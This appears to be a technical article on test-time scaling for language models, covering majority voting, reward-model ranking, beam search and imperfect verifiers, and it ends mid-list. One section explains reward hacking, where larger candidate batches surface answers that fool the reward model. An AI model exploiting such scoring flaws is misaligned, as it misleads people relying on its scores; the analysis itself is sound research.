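Chen, Davis and colleagues reverse the condition on α, both in the preprint and in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. By their theorem, accuracy in the 70/30 example should rise forever. The mistake is in the proof, where they treat p₁(1 − p₁) as larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1, although it is smaller. Their simulations agree with the corrected table. With p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.3 and 40% easy questions, the threshold is 0.48, so accuracy should fall from the start, and they found that a single call was best.

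Their formula for the best number of calls is sound. It comes from finding the point at which gains and losses balance:

K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the 70/30 benchmark, K* is 4.55, and the nearest odd number, 5, is the best vote size in the table. The optimum can be much larger when p₁ and p₂ are about equally far from one half. For example, it is about 30 when p₁ = 0.65, p₂ = 0.4 and 60% of the questions are easy.

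Real benchmarks contain more than two levels of difficulty, and a single-sample score is a poor guide to what voting will do. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, plots five curves of voting accuracy that all start at a single-sample score of 0.75. Voting changes nothing if a model always solves three quarters of the questions and never solves the rest, but it raises accuracy to 1 if the model has a 0.75 chance on every question. Liu also constructs a mixture of difficulties for which the curve changes direction infinitely often.

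Predicting the accuracy of large votes from small ones is therefore risky. Chen, Davis and colleagues fitted a curve to results from votes of one to five samples on synthetic data and predicted accuracy for votes of up to 100 samples with very small errors, but the questions in that data had exactly two levels of difficulty. Liu proves that, without such an assumption about difficulty, two benchmarks can look identical at a given number of samples per question and still differ in accuracy with larger votes.

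### The GPT-3.5 experiments

Chen, Davis and colleagues tested voting with GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions: high-school physics from the MMLU benchmark, TruthfulQA, graduate-level science from GPQA, and AVeriTeC, in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. They collected 400 answers to each question, simulated votes of various sizes by drawing from that pool, and averaged the results across 1,000 runs.

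On the physics questions, voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. By the researchers' definition, about 53% of the questions were easy and 47% were hard. Accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on AVeriTeC also rose and then fell. On one of its claims, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote always gets it right. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote always settles on the wrong verdict.

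The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, which makes samples very similar. A higher temperature could move questions from one group to the other, so the 53/47 split describes GPT-3.5 at that setting.

They also tested Filter-Vote, which asks the model to judge whether each answer is correct. Voting then picks the most common answer among those judged correct, or among all the answers if the filter rejects every one. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2 and the most common mistake 0.3. If the filter passes 80% of the correct answers and 40% of those mistakes, the ratio of correct answers to those mistakes becomes 0.16 to 0.12, and voting finds the right answer. If it passes 60% of the mistakes instead, the ratio is 0.16 to 0.18 and voting still fails.

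With GPT-3.5 as its own filter, Filter-Vote's accuracy on the physics questions first fell and then rose, the opposite of plain voting's pattern. On TruthfulQA, its best result was below plain voting's.

### When wrong answers agree

Majority voting is most reliable when a model's wrong answers differ from one another, and models that reason at length seem to make less varied mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using about 75,000 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn at random were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On tasks with open-ended answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. This doesn't mean reasoning makes models less accurate, but when they are wrong, disagreement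 among their samples is less likely to reveal it.

Small models can do badly on hard material for the same reason. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on hard science problems, and voting lowered expected accuracy on most of them. The paper also tests whether the level of agreement or the randomness of the model's token choices could warn that voting would backfire, and neither did so reliably. This is compatible with the link between agreement and accuracy that Wang, Wei and colleagues saw on GSM8K. Across a mix of questions, agreement can go along with accuracy because samples often agree on easy questions. On a hard question, strong agreement doesn't show whether the popular answer is right.

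Bay and Yearick recommend making answers less correlated. One way to try this is to vary the instructions in the prompt from one sample to the next, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, coverage at 100 samples rose from 82% to 90%. But their theory and experiments indicate that this variety doesn't improve majority voting. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred samples is correct, while the vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than the most popular wrong one.

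### Answers that do not match

Voting can fail even when the correct answer is the most common one, because the software may count equivalent answers as different. Suppose 40% of samples reach the correct value, half of them writing it as 0.5 and half as 1/2, while 30% agree on one mistake. If the software compares answers as text, the mistake wins with 30% of the votes, against 20% for each correct form. Converting every answer to a standard form before counting fixes this for numbers. Wang, Wei and colleagues thought voting could also work for open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree.

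Web agents face this problem at every step. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses the open model gpt-oss-120b to operate a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step, they sampled several candidate actions, used a second language model to merge equivalent ones, such as "N/A" and "Not found", and carried out the most common action.

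| Candidates per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per Online-Mind2Web task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, where tasks take 8 to 12 steps, voting helped a little before the gains levelled off. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks use real websites and take about 17 steps, success fell by a third while the token count rose about twentyfold.

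Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is votes splitting among actions that are worded differently but mean the same thing. That remains a guess, since the merging step should have removed much of the splitting. The most common action at a decisive step may also have simply been wrong, in which case more votes would make the agent more likely to choose it. A single bad step can ruin a long task, so small losses in accuracy at each step add up. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through 17 steps without error only 42% of the time. The Online-Mind2Web figures also come from one run, scored by a language model. The drop is about 23 of 300 tasks, which is too large to confidently attribute to chance, but the run is worth repeating before anyone relies on the exact size.

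An arbiter, which is another call to the same model, can replace the vote by reading the candidates and picking one. This raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% with five candidates per step, but the arbiter sometimes overruled a correct consensus. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates such regressions from rescues, in which an override replaces a wrong answer with a right one, because a single accuracy figure combines them. To reduce these regressions, Lee and colleagues called the arbiter only when the vote was close or widely spread. This improved success by up to 11.8% over plain voting and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

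### Voting on what programs do

Correct programs should produce the same outputs even when their text differs. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, use this in what they call functional majority voting:

1. Sample N programs.
2. Run each one on the same K test inputs and record the outputs.
3. Discard any program that crashes, times out or gives output in an invalid format.
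4. Score each remaining program by counting, over all the other programs and all the inputs, how often its output matches theirs.
5. Return the program with the highest score.

In symbols, if o(i, k) is the output of program i on input k, the score is

S(i) = Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_k 1[o(i, k) = o(j, k)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. Matching on some inputs earns partial credit. Here are four programs on three inputs:

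| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

No two of the four programs agree on every input, so a vote that required exact matches would end in a four-way tie. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes such a method, which groups programs only if they behave identically on all the inputs. A vote that gives partial credit for agreement on some inputs selects program A. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) explains that this is often the right choice because partly correct programs tend to fail on different special cases, so each resembles the fully correct program more than it resembles the others.

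Launer and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, with 64 samples per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, a single sample solved 30.8% of the problems on average and functional voting solved 41.2%. Coverage was 48.9%, so voting achieved more than half of the possible gain.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Self-Play* that the method needs test inputs but not the expected outputs, whereas rejection sampling needs both. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own inputs, but a user would normally have to write inputs or ask a model for them. If those inputs miss an important special case, a wrong program can produce the same outputs as a right one. When Launer and colleagues used the votes as a training signal, they also found that the models often agreed on incorrect programs and that training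 then reinforced the errors.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Plain majority voting counts every sample equally. Votes can also be weighted by the probability the model gave to its own text, or by a reward model's score. In 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that weighting by raw probability gave PaLM-540B an accuracy of 59.9% on GSM8K, instead of the plain vote's 74.4%. A raw probability is a product over all the tokens, so it is usually smaller for longer solutions. Correcting for length brought accuracy to 74.1%, practically the same as the plain vote, because the corrected probabilities were about equal for nearly all the solutions.

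DeepConf, a newer method, computes confidence from the model's token probabilities along its reasoning, then drops low-confidence samples or gives them less weight. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its best version scored 43.8% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for plain voting. On Online-Mind2Web, its versions ranged from 18.3% to 24.7%. Some commercial services don't provide the token probabilities it needs.

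Althoubi's results are more discouraging, since none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat plain voting after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In one model, a higher probability for the final answer went with correctness when reasoning was off but with error when it was on. Anyone using such weights would therefore need to check them on labelled questions, with the same model in the same mode.

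### Stopping early

The simplest rule for ending a vote early is to stop when the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of votes left, which loses no accuracy. With a budget of 40 samples, an answer that reaches 21 votes has won. If each sample has a 0.9 chance of giving that answer, reaching 21 votes takes about 23 samples on average.

More aggressive stopping rules use a statistical estimate of the gap between the top two answers. *BARS* (2026) describes a rule that can stop early with an answer, vote once the sampling budget runs out, or refuse to answer. One mode of the rule has proven limits on its error rates but needs many samples. With a gap of 0.8, one version of this mode used almost the whole budget and another needed about 90 samples on average. If there are only two answers, a gap of 0.8 means probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and five votes would find the leader 99% of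 the time. The guarantee takes more samples because the user doesn't know the gap in advance. A more practical mode uses fewer samples but has no such guarantee.

Chen, Davis and colleagues' optimum also stops voting early, but to improve accuracy. It sets one vote size for a whole benchmark, small enough to limit the loss of accuracy on hard questions, and estimating it requires some questions with known answers. A rule based on the gap decides when to stop on each question and needs no known answers, but it can only establish which answer the generator gives most often.

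## What does ranking with a reward model add, and why can more candidates make it worse?

A correct answer that appears in one sample out of forty has almost no chance of winning a majority vote. A ranker can still return it, as long as its score is higher than the other thirty-nine. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested this on GSM8K, which they built for the study. They called their reward model a verifier and trained it in three steps:

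1. Train a GPT-3 model briefly on the training problems, so that it can serve as the generator.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer matches the key.
3. Train a second model to predict, from a problem and a solution, the probability that the solution is correct.

They then ran best-of-N on the test problems with N = 100. This improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. (It didn't save computation at run time, since a hundred samples from a model with 6 billion parameters cost more than three times as much as one from a model with 175 billion.)

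With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem grew to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search is more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that a large generator with a small reward model did much better than the reverse, which they took as a hint that the reward model often relies on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such cues can still help a lot. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes small models that passed 80% on GSM8K with the help of a separately trained reward model.

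### Three kinds of training labels

Correctness labels, like those of Cobbe and colleagues, are easy to produce wherever an answer key exists. But a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning is also labeled correct, so the reward model learns to give some bad reasoning a high score.

Many tasks have no key, and there developers use human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of picking answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

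P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P for each recorded choice, which makes those choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only differences between scores matter. Preference labels record what people like, which is not always correct, and reward models can learn to favour certain formatting.

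The third kind of label applies to single steps of a solution, and a model trained on such labels is called a process reward model. The labels can come from people or from the generator itself. To get labels from the generator, a program has it complete an unfinished solution several times and calculates the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. This fraction estimates the unfinished solution's value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Value can differ from correctness because a correct step may not help solve the problem.

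Ranking complete solutions requires reducing each solution's step scores to one number. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) reports that the minimum step score worked best for a model that scores the correctness of steps, while the last step's score worked best for a model that estimates value. This makes sense because one wrong step can ruin a solution, whereas a value estimate at the end takes the whole solution into account.

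Expensive step labels may add little when the task is to rank finished solutions. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained without large-scale step labels averaged 74.4% in best-of-N on MATH problems, across six generators and batches of 8 to 128 candidates. A well-known process reward model trained with such labels averaged 74.1%.

### A larger batch finds the overrated answers

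Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any batch size. Real reward models make mistakes, and some of those mistakes matter more as the batch grows.

Take the problem on which each sample has a 0.2 chance of being correct. Suppose the reward model scores every correct answer above almost every wrong one, but 1% of samples are wrong answers of a peculiar kind that score higher still. Best-of-N then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct answer and none of the overrated ones. The chance of no overrated answer is 0.99^N, and the chance of neither an overrated nor a correct one is 0.79^N, so

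accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.79^N

| Candidates | At least one correct | Best-of-N, 1% overrated | Best-of-N, 0.1% overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |

Accuracy peaks at 14 candidates and then collapses. Making the answers that the reward model overrates ten times rarer raises the peak and delays the collapse until there are about ten times as many candidates, but does not prevent it. Researchers call this collapse over-optimisation or reward hacking.

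Even the worse of these two reward models would look excellent in an ordinary test. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it scores the correct one higher 98.75% of the time. What matters for a large batch is the very top of the ranking, which an average over pairs hardly reflects. (The ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers above each cut-off against the share of wrong ones, does show it.)

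Random noise in the scores would not be enough to cause a decline. Suppose each score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z with mean zero, and both follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality of an answer with score s:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If answer quality and the noise in the scores vary equally, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Choosing from a larger batch then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but on average the chosen answer is never worse than one from a smaller batch. Accuracy falls only if the scoring errors follow a different pattern, such as large errors on rare answers.

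### Measuring the decline

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and checked the gold score of the answers it selected.

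They measured the amount of optimisation by how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the generator's own. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranks. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999 = 5.91.

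With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be easy to miss. If the peak is at 100 candidates, for example, the formula gives 86% of the maximum gain with 10 candidates and 92% with 1,000. The whole gain would be lost at about five million candidates.

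Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and batches of up to 8,192. The gain at the best batch size grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root form is less certain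 than the finding that the gain grows slowly.

Their theory also says how hard to optimise. In a model where answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

Here K is the divergence from the generator, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. A user who collects more preference data can therefore use a larger batch. Both studies measure agreement with another reward model, and a gold model and its proxies may share errors that people would notice.

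### What a faulty reward model allows

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well the best possible method could do with a given reward model, and whether best-of-N matches it. The answer depends on two quantities.

The first is the reward model's mean squared error, ε², which is the average of (score − true reward)² over the generator's samples. For a math problem, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

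The second, C, measures how well the generator covers good answers. It compares the generator's distribution π with an ideal distribution π* that produces only good ones:

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

If π* produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, then C is 1/p, where p is the single-sample accuracy. When p = 0.2, C is 5, which is also the average number of attempts needed to get a correct answer with an oracle verifier.

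Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there are cases in which its expected reward falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

In an extreme case, a reward model can have a small average error and still be useless for choosing an answer. Suppose a problem has p = 0.01 and the model scores every answer 0. It is wrong only about the correct answers, so its mean squared error is just 0.01, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With C = 100, the formula gives a shortfall of at least 0.25.

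For best-of-N they also prove an upper limit on the shortfall. Leaving out constants, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because a batch of N will often contain an answer from the rarest 1/N of the distribution, where the reward model's error can be as large as √(N × ε²) even if its average squared error is ε². The loss has been shown to grow this way in some cases.

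The best N balances the two terms and is proportional to (C × log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Even with this N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), more slowly than the ε in the general limit. A user rarely knows C or ε for a particular prompt, so they can't easily tell at what point extra candidates start to make the result worse.

### Choosing less greedily

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, avoids always taking the top score:

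1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β, a number the user sets.
3. Go through a batch of N samples and accept each with probability max(0, score − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted sample, or one further random sample if none passes.

In the earlier problem, 20% of answers are correct and 1% are overrated. If correct answers score 0.9, overrated ones 1 and the rest 0, setting β to 0.19 makes the cut-off λ equal to 0. The procedure then accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9 and an overrated one with probability 1, and it never accepts the rest. It therefore accepts 19% of all samples, made up of 18% correct answers and 1% overrated ones, so about 95% of accepted answers are correct. This share is the same whether N is 100 or 100,000, because overrated answers remain rare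 among the samples and a high score can raise their chance of selection only by a limited factor. With 100 candidates, best-of-N would choose a correct answer only 37% of the time.

Accuracy depends heavily on β. With β = 1, λ falls to −0.81, many ordinary wrong answers pass, and accuracy is only 34%. With β below 0.001, only the overrated answers pass. Huang and colleagues prove that if β suits the problem, the shortfall is proportional to √(C × ε²), which matches the general limit except for a constant. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

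The tests of both methods used GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU. The GSM8K results below are for the small model Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples and four reward models. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with the generator alone.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
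| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, ranking 8,192 candidates was worse than not ranking at all, and pessimism avoided this loss. With the two strongest, best-of-N did at least as well as pessimism. The margins of error are about one point, so only the first row shows a clear difference. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect the gap is small because the rewards are binary (right or wrong), and under their theory best-of-N is then close to optimal if N is well chosen.

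Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it holds back unusual answers whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. They instead subtract a penalty from each score. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model's scores evidently lowered accuracy, since ranking by the penalty alone ended at 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the two combined and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

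In many experiments, performance does not decline as candidates are added. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that best-of-N improved consistently with N when a language model scored open-ended answers. Generative reward models, which read the candidates and write out their choice, can also beat majority voting after training, as *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

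Ranking candidates by a poor score can lower accuracy even with recent reasoning models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on competition mathematics. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token lowered accuracy from 75.56% with one candidate to 65.83% with 80. A plain majority vote over the same answers reached 78.33%.

### Pruning unfinished solutions

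A reward model that scores single steps can also intervene before a solution is complete. The usual method is step-level beam search:

1. Generate K candidates for the first step.
2. Score them and keep the best b.
3. Continue each survivor in K/b different ways, which gives K candidates again.
4. Repeat until the b surviving solutions are complete.

If the scores are good enough, this saves computation by not finishing solutions that have already gone wrong. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scores on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping up to four paths. With a process reward model, keeping four paths instead of one raised the accuracy of three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The other score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model that generated it. With perplexity,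 one model's accuracy stayed flat and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

They also derive a limit on the number of candidates n at each selection. Their model has one correct candidate, whose quality is Δ above that of the n − 1 wrong ones, and the scores have noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from the noise. This bonus reaches Δ at

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

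The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. If a fixed share of candidates were correct, this kind of noise would not make a larger pool worse. Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as pessimistic, and search may keep helping beyond it.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and plain repeated sampling, and found that beam search lost its advantage as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. With 16 solutions, repeated sampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points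 at 32. The gap was widest on hard problems, where guidance should be most useful.

The comparison favors search because it counts only complete solutions. Search generated eight candidates per step for every path it kept, so it used far more computation for the same number of solutions. A user who must pick one answer with an imperfect ranker could still prefer a smaller, better-filtered set, even if its coverage is lower.

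To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each unfinished candidate several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with a value model, the search had valid candidates at some step but discarded them all. Repeated sampling can't fail in this way, because it generates each solution independently. Selecting candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, kept a valid candidate more often than always taking the top scores. The improvement ranged from 1.6 points on GSM8K to 11.8 on MATH problems of a difficulty level missing from the training data.

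### Small errors compound, and backtracking can undo them

Even small errors in step scores can add up over a long solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with strings of letters. A generator writes a, b or c with equal probability, and the task is to sample evenly from the strings without a c. The guided sampler picks each next letter with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the estimated value of the resulting string. In this example, the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a.

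The sampler then picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 a's, while an even sampler would write 5,000, give or take 50. The two samplers produce almost entirely different strings, although no single estimate was off by more than 10%. Every string still satisfies the rule, so the errors affect the range of answers, not their correctness.

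In the second example, the value estimates are accurate but arrive one step late. They can't help choose the current step, so the guided sampler does no better than the generator. They do show whether the previous step was good, but only a sampler that can go back can use that information.

Rohatgi and colleagues built such a sampler, called VGB. At each move it either stays where it is, with probability one half, or chooses among these options:

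- Add a next step, with weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer solution.
- Delete the last step, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current solution.

The sampler moves to an overrated partial solution too often, but its inflated value also makes the sampler more likely to back out of it. Over a long run, the two effects cancel. If the check on finished solutions is exact, the sampler produces them in the right proportions even though the values of partial solutions are wrong.

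This accuracy takes more time. For a solution of H steps, the proven bound on the number of moves grows roughly as H², and the basic version may need about H restarts before it ends on a complete solution. Very large errors in the values slow it down further. Without an exact final check, the guarantee is weaker, but errors still don't compound with length as they do for the one-way sampler.

The experiments so far are small. On strings of matched brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than step-by-step versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling did. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths than the one-way sampler, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two samplers were about equal on the mix of data types and on variety. Most of these gains required extra computation.

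## Why does an imperfect check put a ceiling on accuracy?

A resampling loop stops as soon as its check accepts an answer. If that answer is wrong, a larger budget can't correct it, because the loop never draws the remaining samples. How often this happens depends on the quality of the check and on how often the generator is right.

### The precision formula

Let p be the single-sample accuracy on a problem, t the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives the precision, which is the probability that an accepted answer is correct:

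precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The formula does not include the number of samples. Every sample for a given problem has the same chance of being correct and the same chance of passing the check, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first.

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. On the problem with a 0.2 chance of success per sample, a hundred samples contain on average 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. The check accepts the 20 correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 20/28, or 0.71. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the check accepts on average 2 correct answers and 9.8 wrong ones per hundred samples, so its precision is 2/11.8, or 0.17.

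Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of returning a correct answer within N samples:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The second factor is the probability that the check accepts at least one of the N samples. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the probability of success approaches the check's precision and can't exceed it. The possible outcomes for the 0.2 problem are as follows.

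| Samples allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Correct answer with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.29 | under 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |

With few samples, the imperfect check does almost as well as the oracle. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the probability of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the fraction of wrong answers the check accepts. If the check accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, false positives lower the probability of success over ten samples by at most one percentage point. The ceiling matters when N or f is large.

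The ceiling is also easy to overlook, because an evaluator who used the same check to score the results would count every accepted answer as correct and measure an accuracy of 0.96 after ten samples instead of 0.69. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gap they found if they had used the same tests for checking and for scoring.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 10 in this example. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4 for the 0.2 generator, but only from 1:49 to 10:49 for the 0.02 generator. A weaker generator therefore needs a stricter check to reach the same precision. For a precision of 0.9, the check can accept at most one in 36 wrong answers from the 0.2 generator and at most one in 441 from the 0.02 generator.

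False negatives also do more harm here than with an oracle, where they only increase the number of samples needed. If the check rejects half of all correct answers and still accepts 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling on the problem where 20% of samples are correct falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

### When a weaker model can never catch up

Suppose a stronger model solves the same problem 75% of the time. One unchecked attempt by that model is better than anything the 0.2 generator can achieve by resampling with this check, because 0.75 is above the ceiling of 0.71. Stroebl and colleagues state the general condition:

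P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that the check accepts)

If this holds, the weak model cannot match a single attempt by the strong one, however large its budget. *Inference Scaling FLaws* (2024), the first version of their paper, calls this "no free lunch". The condition does not always hold. With the same check, a generator that is right 24% of the time has an accuracy ceiling of 76% and would overtake the stronger model given enough attempts.

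A benchmark's ceiling is the average of the ceilings on its problems, which can differ greatly. Suppose half the problems have perfect checks and the other half have checks that accept 10% of wrong answers. With unlimited samples, a generator with p = 0.2 on every problem and one with p = 0.02 both reach an accuracy of 1 on the perfectly checked half. On the other half, the stronger generator reaches 0.71 and the weaker one 0.17, so their averages over the whole benchmark are 0.86 and 0.58.

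### The HumanEval and MBPP experiment

Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings by applying a weak check and a much better one to the same tasks. The weak check was the few human-written tests that come with each task in HumanEval and MBPP. The better check added many more tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that another group made in 2023. A solution that passed the original tests counted as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. If the extended tests miss some bugs too, the true ceilings are lower than the measured ones.

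They removed tasks on which the two sets of tests conflicted:

- **HumanEval:** Of 164 tasks, they dropped 14 on which some solutions passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left 150.
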